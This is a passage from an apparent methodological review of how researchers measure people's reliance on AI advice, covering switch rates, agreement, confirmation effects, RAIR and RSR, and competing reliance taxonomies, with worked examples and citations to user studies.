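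Still, a result from Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, with 72 participants, suggests how the switch rate could have risen with little change in agreement. Showing confidence figures increased switching mainly when the model was more than 80% confident, and people seldom disagreed with it on those cases. Suppose a participant initially disagrees on one of eight such cases. If the chance of switching on that case rises from 40% to 80%, average agreement rises by only five percentage points across the eight cases and by one point across all forty.

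That first experiment also used "switch percentage" in two senses. Half of its participants never saw the model's predictions and could only choose whether to hand each decision to the model. For them, Zhang and colleagues calculated the percentage over all trials. The three-group comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it saw the predictions.

When a participant's own prediction matched the model's, the software submitted it automatically. The trial counted as agreement even though the participant made no decision after seeing the advice. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard switching, which requires a deliberate choice, as the stricter measure of trust. Because participants could not change a confirmed answer, the study also could not measure how people respond to confirmation.

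### Several advisers at once

When there is more than one adviser, a researcher has to decide whose answer counts as the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, 260 people each judged 50 cases with help from one, three or five AIs. They predicted income, the outcome of speed dates, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. Each AI was right on 35 of the 50 cases, but the AIs made different mistakes.

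The researchers used the majority's prediction as the advice. A majority always exists when an odd number of advisers choose between two options, but using it as the advice affects what the rates mean. Suppose a person's first answer matches two of five AIs. The trial counts as an initial disagreement with the advice and, if the person keeps the answer, as a refusal to switch, even though two AIs supported it. If the person instead sides first with three AIs and then moves to the answer of the other two, the advice may well have changed the decision, but the trial is excluded from the switch rate because the first answer agreed with the majority.

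Several conditions had high agreement but modest switching. The last column below shows initial agreement, calculated from the linking formula. These values are approximate because the published rates are averages over participants.

| Task and advisers | Agreement | Switching | Implied initial agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, one AI | 80% | 33% | 70% |
| Reoffending, five AIs, one dissenting | 85% | 38% | 76% |
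| Speed dates, five AIs, one dissenting | 79% | 42% | 64% |
| Income, three AIs, one dissenting | 73% | 44% | 52% |

People predicting reoffending with a four-to-one panel had the highest agreement rate in the table, at 85%, but they kept their own answer on most of the trials where they first disagreed with the majority. People predicting income with a two-to-one panel switched slightly more often after disagreeing, but their agreement rate was 12 points lower because their first answers had matched the majority's much less often.

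The two rates also changed differently with panel size. For reoffending, agreement rose from 80% with one AI to 83% with three and 85% with five, and the difference between one and five was statistically significant. The switch rate rose from 33% with one AI to 40% with three and five, but the differences were not significant. The researchers concluded that larger panels had not increased reliance. The formula implies that initial agreement rose from about 70% with one AI to 75% with five. The majority prediction of five AIs may have matched people's first answers more often than a single AI's prediction did, which would account for about three of the five percentage points by which final agreement rose.

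The evidence for this conclusion is limited, however, because each group had fewer than thirty people and their switch rates varied widely. The data are compatible with anything from a small fall in switching to a rise of about twenty percentage points.

Consensus within a panel was more clearly associated with switching. With three AIs, people adopted unanimous advice on 84% of initial disagreements about income, compared with 44% when the AIs were split. The figures were 56% and 28% for reoffending, and 63% and 35% for speed dates. Unlike the agreement rates for the same panels, these figures exclude cases where people already shared the AIs' view. However, the AIs may still have been unanimous on cases where people's mistakes were easy to correct.

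In a follow-up with 88 new participants, the researchers gave the three AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone. Neither the agreement rate nor the switch rate changed significantly on any of the tasks.

With two advisers, there may be no majority. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players worked with two AI teammates. On bonus questions, the human players agreed on a guess, saw each AI's answer with its confidence and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AIs' answers, so about 92% matched at least one. That figure is hard to compare with the agreement rate for a single adviser, because when two advisers disagree, a final answer can match either one.

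Teams switched 68% of the time on average, 82% when both AIs gave the same correct answer, and 45% when the AIs differed. On about half the questions, the players began with no answer or one they were not confident in, and in those cases they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Filling in a blank counts as a change that follows advice, but it is weak evidence of how readily players give up an answer they believe.

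### Advice that leaves the answer unchanged

In the running example, the aid agrees with the user's first answer on 62 of 100 trials. The switch rate does not measure any effect the advice has on those trials.

In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to read eight short descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses for each, and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. Participants then heard a recommendation in a synthetic voice, chose again and rated their confidence again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half would confirm each participant's choice and half would contradict it.

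People changed their diagnosis on 45.7% of trials after a contradiction, but on only 1.2% (4 of 324) after a confirmation. Their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 after a confirmation. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) also found that participants almost never changed an answer that the AI had confirmed and tended to become more confident in it.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when the aid agrees. The user in the running example is right on 70% of all trials, but on 90% (56 of 62) of the trials where the aid agrees. When the two disagree, the user's first answer is right only 37% of the time and the aid's is right 63% of the time. A user with no other information should therefore be nearly as confident after switching as before, and much less confident after keeping the first answer.

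When participants in Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study switched, their confidence rose by 0.24 points, which is close to this pattern. When they kept their diagnosis against the advice, their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, far less than it rose when the advice confirmed their diagnosis. The researchers interpret this asymmetry as confirmation bias. But participants who kept their diagnosis may have had good reasons, and because the researchers scored no diagnosis as correct, their data cannot show whether the confidence was misplaced.

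A person's confidence can also shift toward the AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns*, the average gap between a participant's confidence and the AI's shrank from 7.9 points before the advice to 3.0 after it, although most answers stayed the same.

Confirmation may also affect how carefully people check their work. In Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' study, participants took an average of 2.7 seconds after the recommendation finished playing to choose a final diagnosis if it had confirmed their view, and 6.0 seconds if it had contradicted them. No group answered twice without advice, so it is unclear whether confirmation shortened checking or contradiction prolonged it.

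Switching is also related to how long people spend on their first answer, before they see the advice. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched on 42.9% of initial disagreements, but the odds of a switch fell by 18% when the time spent on the first answer doubled. If users hurry their first answers because they know advice is coming, those baseline answers will already reflect some of the effect of having an aid.

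Whether confirmation counts as reliance depends on what the user would have done without the advice. If they would have kept their answer anyway, the advice did not determine their choice, even if it made them feel surer. But suppose the user in the running example was unsure about some of the 62 confirmed answers and, without the aid, would have reconsidered and changed five of them. The advice then determined 24 final answers (the 19 switches and these five), though the switch rate is still 50%. To detect the extra five, a researcher would need a comparison group that reconsiders its answers without seeing any advice.

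The danger is greatest when the user and the aid make the same mistake. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe the result as "false confirmation", in which an AI estimate that mirrored a pathologist's error reinforced it. The task was numerical, but the same thing can happen when the answers are categories, and the record would then show only an unchanged wrong answer.

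The trivia tournaments provide a related example in which answers were either right or wrong. Overall, teams seldom missed a correct answer that an AI offered. But when their first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, they failed to adopt a correct one 64.5% of the time. The questions may partly explain this, since a mistake that players and an AI both make is probably a tempting one. Gor and colleagues classify these failures as under-reliance on AI, although in each case an AI teammate agreed with the team's mistake.

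## Why equal switch rates can mean different things

Two groups can both switch on half of their initial disagreements and still treat advice very differently. The switch rate describes only the trials on which the user and the aid first disagreed. Those trials are not a random sample of the task, because where disagreements occur depends on how accurate the user and the aid are and on which cases people find hard.

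### Who is right when user and aid disagree

With two options, exactly one of the two is right whenever they disagree. As before, let h be the user's accuracy before advice and a the aid's. If their errors are independent, the aid alone is right on a(1 − h) of all trials and the user alone on h(1 − a), so

chance that the aid is right, given disagreement = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

In the running example this is 24 of 38 trials, or 63%. The next table applies the formula to an aid that is right on 90% of cases.

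| User's accuracy before advice | Initial disagreement | Aid right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 42% | 86% |
| 70% | 34% | 79% |
| 80% | 26% | 69% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 95% | 14% | 32% |

Suppose the users with 60% and 90% accuracy both switch on half of their disagreements with the aid, and neither can tell when its advice is wrong. The first user switches too rarely, because the aid is right six times out of seven when they disagree. The second user's expected accuracy is 90% whether they switch always, never or at random.

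A second version of the formula doesn't need independent errors. The trials on which only the aid is right must outnumber those on which only the user is right by a − h, the difference in accuracy. If D is the share of trials with initial disagreement, then

chance that the aid is right, given disagreement = ½ + (a − h) / 2D

When the person and the aid tend to make errors on the same trials, the disagreement rate D falls, and the more accurate of the two is right in a larger share of the disagreements. In the running example, an error correlation of 0.3 would cut disagreement from 38% to 27% of trials and raise the share of disagreements in which the aid is right from 63% to about 69%.

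The skin-cancer experiment in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* shows how much the trials where people and the AI disagree can differ from the task as a whole. Fifty people without medical training classified 15 images as benign or cancerous. Their first answers were right 53% of the time, and the AI was right on 80% of the images. On the 375 trials where they disagreed, the AI was right 77% of the time and the participants 23%. Participants switched to the AI's answer on 53% of those trials.

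### Hard cases and unsure users

Some cases produce far more disagreements than others. In the skin-cancer experiment, accuracy on single images ranged from 6% to 90%. The AI classified both the hardest and the easiest image correctly, so the hardest produced 47 disagreements and the easiest only 5. A switch rate calculated over all disagreements therefore gives the hardest image about nine times as much weight as the easiest.

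Disagreements were just as unevenly spread across the AI's three mistakes. Most participants classified two of those images correctly, which produced 43 and 37 disagreements. On the third, 88% of participants made the same mistake as the AI, leaving only 6 disagreements, so the mistake that was hardest for people to spot barely affects the switch rate.

Switch rates also depend on initial confidence, because people give up uncertain answers more easily. In the same experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the odds of switching by 4%. Ten extra points would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 40%.

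This can make users seem to recognise a better aid when they haven't evaluated it at all. Suppose the user in the running example is confident on half of the trials and right on 90% of those, and guesses on the other half. The user switches on 20% of disagreements when confident and 80% when guessing, however accurate the aid is. If the aid is right on 60% of both kinds of trial, every 100 trials include 21 disagreements where the user is confident and 25 where the user is guessing, so the overall switch rate is 53%. If the aid is right on 95% of both kinds, disagreements where the user is confident fall to 7 while those where the user is guessing stay at 25, so the switch rate rises to 67%.

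Groups with similar average switch rates can also use advice differently. In the income experiment by Papantonis and Belle, one group saw the model's confidence in each prediction. A second group also saw that the model was right on 91% of its "less than $100,000" predictions but only 59% of its "more than $100,000" predictions. The groups' overall switch rates were 37% and 45%. When participants were unsure and the model was confident, the first group switched about equally often for "less than" and "more than" predictions (60% and 57%), while the second group's rates were 89% and 41%. These figures come from small subsets of trials, and Papantonis and Belle treat them as only suggestive.

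Researchers can check whether two groups faced similar disagreements by sorting the disagreements by confidence. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of how well people's confidence matches their accuracy, reports how often each combination of human and AI confidence occurred among the initial disagreements.

### Equal switching with good and bad advisers

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, found that people switched at nearly equal rates with advisers of very different quality. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed who was telling the truth. After guessing on five transcripts, they saw an AI's guess for each and chose whether to submit their own guess or the AI's.

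The AI was a version of GPT-4 that had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers created three advisers from it by choosing sets of five transcripts on which it had been right once, twice or three times. They told half the participants how many of the five guesses were right.

| AI's correct guesses | Switching, accuracy not stated | Switching, accuracy stated | Change in users' accuracy, accuracy not stated |
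|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22% | 14% | −4.6 points |
| 2 of 5 | 24% | 17% | −2.2 points |
| 3 of 5 | 25% | 23% | +10.4 points |

Without the accuracy statement, people followed the worst adviser almost as often as the best, with opposite results. The groups seem to have switched at similar rates because they held similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy. When the researchers asked how many of the five guesses the AI had got right, the average answer was between 2.7 and 2.9 in all three groups.

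Bhattacharya and colleagues call the three undisclosed rates statistically equivalent, meaning that the differences were not significant, which is weaker than showing that the rates are equal. The gap in switch rates between the best and worst advisers was 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +9, so moderately more switching to the best adviser remains possible.

The percentages also have a different denominator from the switch rate defined earlier. The 22% is 98 switches out of all 455 decisions, including those where the participant had already chosen the AI's answer. If participants' first guesses among the three contestants were unrelated to the AI's, about two thirds of them would differ from it. The three rates would then be roughly 32%, 36% and 37% of disagreements.

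Participants read different transcripts for each adviser, which weakens comparisons down the columns. Their first guesses were right 28% of the time on the worst adviser's transcripts, and 41% and 37% of the time on the other two sets. Differences between the transcripts may therefore have offset differences in how people treated the advisers, leaving the switch rates nearly equal. Comparisons across the rows are much safer because people in both conditions read the same transcripts, saw the same advice, and made their first guesses before learning the AI's accuracy. The accuracy statement reduced switching by about 8 percentage points for the worst adviser and 7 for the middle one, while the 2-point fall for the best was not significant.

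### When randomised comparisons work

Random assignment makes switch rates comparable if both groups see the same cases and advice, and if the treatment cannot affect their first answers. The two groups' initial disagreements with the advice should then differ only by chance.

In most sequential experiments, the third condition holds only for the first trial. Participants who see an explanation on trial 1 may use what they learned from it when giving a first answer on trial 2. Suppose explanations raise the user's accuracy in the running example from 70% to 80%. User and aid would then be equally accurate, and the aid would be right on 50% of disagreements instead of 63%. If the user's extra knowledge removed the easiest disagreements, the switch rate could change even though the user would respond to advice on any remaining case as before. Bhattacharya and colleagues avoided this problem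 by collecting all five first guesses before showing any advice, but this design requires participants to return to cases they read some time ago.

Switch rates are also hard to compare across trials with different advice, even when the same people judge every trial. In *More Isn't Always Better*, people predicted income with advice from five AIs. When they disagreed with the majority of the AIs, they adopted its answer 88% of the time if the AIs were unanimous, 74% if one dissented and 30% if two did. The AIs were 70% accurate and people alone were about 64% accurate, so if all their errors were independent, the majority would be right in about 97% of disagreements with a unanimous panel, 88% with one dissenter and 57% with two. The switch rate could therefore fall because people respond sensibly to weaker evidence, because they feel less pressure to conform when the panel is divided, or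 both.

### How earlier agreement affects later switching

People who never learn whether an adviser was right may judge it by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) proposed in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people give more weight to agreement and disagreement on questions where they are confident. Someone who is sure of an answer can be nearly as sure that an adviser that disagrees is wrong.

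Users who judge an aid by how often it agrees with them make predictable mistakes about its accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung point out that the resulting estimate is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong, which is the formula for coincidental agreement. The user in the running example would rate the aid as 62% accurate when it is really 80% accurate. An equally accurate aid whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the user's would seem better, at 73%.

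Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested whether people's reliance on a model depends on how often it agrees with them when they are confident. Their 301 participants predicted the outcomes of 30 speed dates. For the first 20, the researchers chose dates on which most people in a pilot study had given the same prediction with high confidence. The model matched those majority predictions on 40%, 70% or 100% of the 20 dates, depending on the group. It disagreed with correct and incorrect majority predictions equally often, which kept its accuracy at 70% in every group. Participants received no feedback.

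Everyone then judged the same ten harder dates with the same advice. People who had experienced the most agreement switched about half a standard deviation more often than those who had experienced the least. They also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable, although it had been right equally often in all groups.

In a second experiment, 466 people saw the model's accuracy on the first 20 dates, which was either 50% or 80%. The reported accuracy affected later switching, but earlier agreement no longer had an overall effect. If anything, people who had agreed less with the 80% model switched more afterwards. Lu and Yin suggest that these participants had started to doubt their own ability.

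A third experiment varied whether agreements and disagreements fell on dates that people felt sure about. Disagreements on those dates reduced later switching only if the agreements had also been on dates people felt sure about. This evidence is less secure because the participants analysed were no longer a random split of the original sample. The four groups differed in how often they agreed with the model, so Lu and Yin made the groups' agreement similar by analysing only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with it on at most eight of the first twelve dates.

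These results suggest a second way that skill can affect the switch rate, besides changing which trials count as disagreements. A skilled user and an accurate aid will agree on many cases where the user feels sure. Without feedback, this agreement could make the user more willing to switch, even though a skilled user has less to gain from it.

### Changes of mind without advice

People sometimes change an answer just because they look at it again. In *(De)Noise* (2024), participants estimated the prices of 30 apartments and then reviewed their estimates. Those in the control condition changed about 29% of them. Revision should be rarer when the answers are categories, because a small adjustment to a price counts as a change but a small loss of confidence in "genuine" does not. If someone in a two-option task does revise an answer that the advice contradicted, the new answer must match the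 advice, so the revision counts as a switch.

The remedy is a control group, or a set of control trials, in which people answer twice without seeing advice. *Social Conformity in Autism* used such trials in a memory test. Participants judged whether words were old or new, and later saw four other people's or four computers' answers before judging again. Control trials showed "XX" in place of each answer, so any change of mind reflected forgetting or second thoughts. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) applied the method to language models, replacing the advice with "xx" to measure how often a model's answer changes without new information.

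The control trials have to resemble the disagreements. In the memory experiment, the control words, like the others, were ones that the participant had first answered correctly and with middling confidence. With a separate control group, researchers can compare each of its first answers with the advice the aid would have given, even though nobody in that group sees the advice.

Suppose a control group in the running example, which isn't shown the advice, revises 5% of the answers that match it and 15% of those that contradict it. The second figure is higher because more of those answers are wrong or uncertain. The 50% switch rate should be compared with this 15%, which gives an increase of 35 percentage points from the advice. Subtracting the overall revision rate of about 9% instead would overstate the increase as 41 points.

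Even without such a control, the trials where the advice confirmed the first answer show how often people change an answer for reasons other than contrary advice, although *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance from these trials. Participants in the skin-cancer experiment abandoned a confirmed answer on only 6 of 375 trials. In *ERP correlates of social conformity in a line judgment task*, people who saw a group's answers changed their own on 60% of trials when the group strongly contradicted them, 16% when it moderately contradicted them, and 7% when it agreed. If second thoughts and slips were equally common in all three conditions, they would account for nearly half of the changes after moderate contradiction. The study also excluded one person for conforming on too few trials, which would tend to raise the average.

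The rate at which people change their answers after the aid agrees with them probably underestimates how often they would have changed their answers on their own in cases where the aid disagrees. When the aid agrees, the first answer is more often right, and the agreement itself discourages second thoughts. But some of these changes may come from people who distrust the aid and do the opposite of what it recommends, which would raise the estimate.

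Frequent departures from confirmed answers also break the simple link between the agreement and switch rates. If C is initial agreement, s the switch rate and d the share of confirmed answers that users abandon, then

agreement rate = C(1 − d) + (1 − C)s

With d at 7%, agreement in the running example would be about 77% instead of 81%, at the same switch rate of 50%.

### Estimating a rate from few disagreements

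Skilled users rarely disagree with accurate aids, so their switch rates are calculated from few trials. If user and aid are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, they will disagree on fewer than four of 20 trials on average. With four disagreements, one extra switch changes a participant's rate by 25 percentage points. About one in fifty such participants would have no disagreements in 20 trials, and about one in seven would have none in ten trials.

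In Papantonis and Belle's income experiment, each participant judged 16 cases. Restricting the analysis to disagreements greatly reduced its statistical power, and the differences between the four groups' switch rates were not significant.

Switch rates based on few disagreements also exaggerate how much people differ. In the skin-cancer experiment, participants' switch rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, but each participant had an average of only 7.5 disagreements. If every participant had been 53% likely to switch at each disagreement, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 18 points. Participants probably did differ in their readiness to switch, but much less than the range suggests.

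A participant whose first answers always match the advice has an undefined switch rate, because it is zero divided by zero. Researchers can leave such people out of the average, but they may well be the most skilled participants. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, the degrees of freedom for switching fell from 298 to 295 when the analysis covered only dates on which the model was right. This suggests that three people never disagreed with the model on those dates.

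Entering zero instead treats having no opportunity to switch as a refusal. For some datasets without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* estimates acceptance case by case from a control group, and it sets acceptance to zero for any case where everyone in that group gave the AI's answer. If one case in five were like this and people accepted advice half the time on the others, the zeros would lower the average from 50% to 40%.

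Even when every rate is defined, there are two ways to combine them. If one participant switches on 1 of 2 disagreements and another on 2 of 20, pooling the trials gives 3 of 22, or 14%, while averaging the two participants' rates gives 30%. Pooling weights each disagreement equally, so participants who often disagree with the aid have more influence on the result. Averaging gives each participant equal weight, even if one rate is based on two trials and another on twenty. Both methods give 53% in the skin-cancer experiment, but they will differ if people who disagree with the aid more often are also less likely to switch.

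### Modelling single switches

Mixed-effects logistic regression avoids choosing between these two averages by modelling each disagreement separately. Instead of calculating a rate for each person, it estimates the odds of a switch, meaning the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching. A simple version for participant i and case j is

log odds of switching = b₀ + b₁ × condition + b₂ × confidence + uᵢ + vⱼ

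Here b₁ is the effect of the experimental condition and b₂ is the effect of the user's initial confidence. The participant term uᵢ is a person's general readiness to switch, and the item term vⱼ is how readily people switch on a particular case. The model assumes that both terms follow a bell curve centered on zero. A participant with two disagreements therefore affects the estimates less than one with twenty, and no switch rate has to be made up for a participant with none.

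Leaving out the item term can make results look more certain than they are. The regression in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* included a participant term but no item term. People switched more when the AI was more confident (p < 0.001), but the AI's underlying confidence varied only from image to image, so the result is based on 15 images, however many people judged them. A few images that were persuasive for some other reason could have produced the same pattern, a possibility that an item term would have allowed for.

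Regression cannot correct every comparison of switch rates. In the lie-detection experiment, each adviser had its own five transcripts, so adding an item term could widen the margin of error but could not separate the adviser's quality from the difficulty of its transcripts. Adjusting for confidence helps when disagreements differ between groups, provided participants rated their confidence before seeing the advice and the treatment had not already influenced those ratings. Even then, the model covers only the cases where people disagreed with the aid.

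To interpret a switch rate, readers first need to know its denominator. Even the review by Raees and Papangelis describes the switch fraction as how often users change their initial decision after seeing the advice, without restricting it to disagreements. A paper should also report the number of disagreements per participant, how many participants had none, and whether the rate was calculated from pooled trials or by averaging participants' rates. Readers also need the accuracy of the first answers and of the advice, both overall and on the disagreements, to judge what switching was likely to achieve. The rate at which people changed answers that the advice agreed with, or revised answers without advice, shows how many switches might have happened anyway.

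## Switches from right to wrong and other correctness-based counts

Two people can have the same agreement rate and the same switch rate even if one uses advice much better than the other. The user in the running example switches on 19 of 38 disagreements, 12 times to a right answer and 7 times to a wrong one. A more discerning user might also switch 19 times, but 17 times to a right answer and only twice to a wrong one. Both would have an agreement rate of 81% and a switch rate of 50%. However, the discerning user would finish with 85 right answers out of 100, compared with 75 for the user in the running example.

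Researchers can tell whether a switch went from right to wrong or from wrong to right only if they know the correct answer. They can then mark the first answer, the advice and the final answer on each trial as right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Trials in the running example | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | Kept a right answer that the aid confirmed |
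| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Abandoned a right answer that the aid confirmed |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | Resisted wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7 | Switched to wrong |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | Accepted a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | Rejected a correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Abandoned a mistake that the aid confirmed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Kept a mistake that the aid confirmed |

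Two rows are empty because this user never abandons a confirmed answer. (With more than two options, the user and the aid can also be wrong in different ways.)

### What to divide by

The seven switches from right to wrong are the clearest cases of overreliance in the table. Researchers disagree about what to divide them by and whether any other trials should also count as overreliance.

| Count | Divided by | Result |
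|---|---|---|
| 7 switches to wrong | 100 trials | 7% |
| 7 switches to wrong | 70 right first answers | 10% |
| 7 switches to wrong | 38 initial disagreements | 18% |
| 7 switches to wrong | 20 wrong recommendations | 35% |
| 7 switches to wrong | 14 trials on which only the user was right | 50% |
| 13 final answers that match wrong advice | 20 wrong recommendations | 65% |

All six percentages describe the same behaviour, but they change differently when conditions change. If a better aid is right on 90 trials instead of 80 and the user treats its advice as before, switches to wrong fall from 7 to 3.5 per hundred trials. They also fall from 18% to 10% of disagreements, and from 10% to 5% of right first answers. The user sees fewer mistakes but is just as likely to accept each one, so the last three percentages do not change. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the better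 aid halved overreliance, and another that it made no difference.

The share of all trials is the right measure for a hospital manager who wants to know how many errors an aid will introduce. To study how well people resist bad advice, a psychologist needs the 50% figure, which excludes the 86 trials where the user had no opportunity to switch from right to wrong.

The 65% has a different numerator. It includes the six trials on which the user had already made the aid's mistake. Someone who never looked at the advice would still match 6 of its 20 wrong recommendations, and so would score 30% for overreliance. With two options, and a user who keeps confirmed answers,

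agreement with wrong advice = (1 − h) + h × (share of contradicted right answers that the user gives up)

where h is the accuracy of the user's first answers on the trials with wrong advice. The term 1 − h has nothing to do with reliance. It shrinks as users become more skilled, so training the user from 70% to 90% accuracy would reduce agreement with wrong advice from 65% to 55% without any change in how the user responds to being contradicted.

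Shared errors can move agreement with wrong advice and switches from right to wrong in opposite directions. If the user's errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the aid's, both would be wrong on about 11.5 trials instead of 6. Agreement with wrong advice would rise from 65% to 79%, but switches to wrong would fall from 7 to about 4, because the user would start with fewer right answers on the trials where the aid is wrong.

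### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that use only the trials on which exactly one of the two parties was right at first. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, covers the cases where the user needed help:

RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the aid's right answer / trials on which the user was first wrong and the aid right

*Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, covers the cases where the user did not:

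RSR = right first answers kept against wrong advice / trials on which the user was first right and the aid wrong

In the running example, RAIR is 12 of 24 and RSR is 7 of 14, so both are 50%. A perfect user would score 100% on each. *Knowing About Knowing* calls the four outcomes behind these fractions positive and negative AI reliance and positive and negative self-reliance. Papers sometimes describe the denominators too briefly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* labels the denominator of RAIR "overall correct AI advice". A reader might take that to mean all 80 right recommendations and get 12 of 80, or 15%, but the paper counts only the recommendations that contradicted a wrong first answer.

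Neither measure means much without the other. A user who copies every recommendation has an RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero. More generally, a user who switches at random on a share s of disagreements has an RAIR of about s and an RSR of about 1 − s, so the two add up to about 100%. Any excess over 100% equals the user's switch rate when the advice is right minus their switch rate when it is wrong. The two measures add up to exactly 100% for the user in the running example, who therefore shows no sign of telling good advice from bad.

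A third measure, *accuracy after initial disagreement*, combines the two kinds of trial into one figure:

accuracy after initial disagreement = right final answers on trials with initial disagreement / all trials with initial disagreement

Here it is (12 + 7) / 38, or 50%. The table compares this user with three others who face the same 100 trials.

| User | Switch rate | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy after disagreement | Final accuracy |
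|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Always switches | 100% | 100% | 0% | 63% | 80% |
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 100% | 37% | 70% |
| Discerning | 50% | 71% | 86% | 76% | 85% |

The user who always switches scores higher than the running example on accuracy after disagreement without judging any recommendation, because the aid is right in 63% of the disagreements. Accuracy after disagreement is useful for checking whether people ended up with the better answer, but an experiment can raise it just by making people more compliant with a good aid. Reporting RAIR and RSR would reveal this, because RAIR would rise and RSR would fall.

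Even high scores on both RAIR and RSR don't prove that users can spot mistakes in advice. The user from the previous section switches on 20% of disagreements when confident and 80% when guessing, however accurate the aid is. If the aid is right on 80% of both kinds of trial, this user has an RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 59%, which sum to 129%, without ever evaluating a recommendation. Knowing when one is guessing is useful, but it doesn't protect against wrong advice during a guess, when this user gives up right answers 80% of the time.

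### Mistakes that the aid confirms

RAIR and RSR leave out the 62 trials on which the user's first answer already matched the advice. Schemmer and colleagues want to measure appropriate reliance, which, according to Raees and Papangelis, they define as people's ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. When the aid repeats a user's wrong answer and the user then submits it, the record doesn't show whether the advice played any part. A measure that includes such trials therefore mixes the user's judgment of the advice with the overlap between the user's answers and the aid's.

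This is a good argument about what a record can show, but the excluded trials can still include harm that these measures miss, through the "false confirmation" described earlier. If the user in the running example would have corrected two of the six shared mistakes without the aid, its confirmation caused two wrong answers, yet RAIR and RSR would both still be 50%.

The user would have made four of those six mistakes anyway, so counting all six as overreliance would also be wrong. If none of the seven switches to wrong would have happened without the advice, wrong advice caused between 7 and 13 wrong answers. Narrowing that range requires evidence about how people answer unaided.

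The excluded trials may also be the ones where a warning would help most, such as those with the skin-cancer image on which most participants made the same mistake as the AI.

### Three classifications and 22 studies

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers label the eight outcomes in three ways, which they call the traditional, appropriateness and dominance views. The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues. Raees and Papangelis credit the dominance view to Cabitza and colleagues, who study how technology can push people toward or away from good decisions.

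| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
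| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

In the traditional column, every right final answer counts as appropriate reliance, so the share of appropriate reliance equals accuracy. Errors count as over-reliance if the advice was wrong and under-reliance if it was right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in the journal version of *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, set a similar standard: to improve on the AI, people must follow its recommendations if and only if they are correct. This is a sound goal for final decisions but a misleading description of behaviour, because a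 user who ignored the aid in the running example would count as relying on it appropriately on 70% of trials.

The dominance view labels every outcome without merging any of them. Its vocabulary is confusing, though. "Over-reliance" here means changing an answer to match the aid's, for better or worse, so a user who accepts a correction shows "beneficial over-reliance". The word "over-reliance" therefore covers 13 trials of the running example in the traditional view and 19 in the dominance view, while the matching label in the appropriateness view covers 7. An appendix to the review gives yet another version, dividing switches to wrong by all initial disagreements, which would make the rate 18%. (Definitions from decision theory differ again, because they start from how often users ought to switch.)

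Of the 22 experiments in the review, 10 took the traditional view, 10 the appropriateness view and 2 the dominance view. The even split is recent, because Schemmer and colleagues published their measures only in 2023. Sixteen experiments reported accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 RAIR, 9 RSR and 5 accuracy after initial disagreement.

Only two of the 22 experiments listed in the review reported both over-reliance and RAIR, so readers usually cannot use the published rates to compare an experiment that reports one measure with an experiment that reports the other. This may explain some of the conflicting results on how to improve reliance. The reviewers counted seven studies in which attempts to improve it had a positive effect, five in which they had a negative effect and six in which they had no clear effect. A treatment that makes people more willing to switch could look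 harmful in a paper that reports only over-reliance and helpful in one that reports only RAIR.

### Negative consultations in medicine

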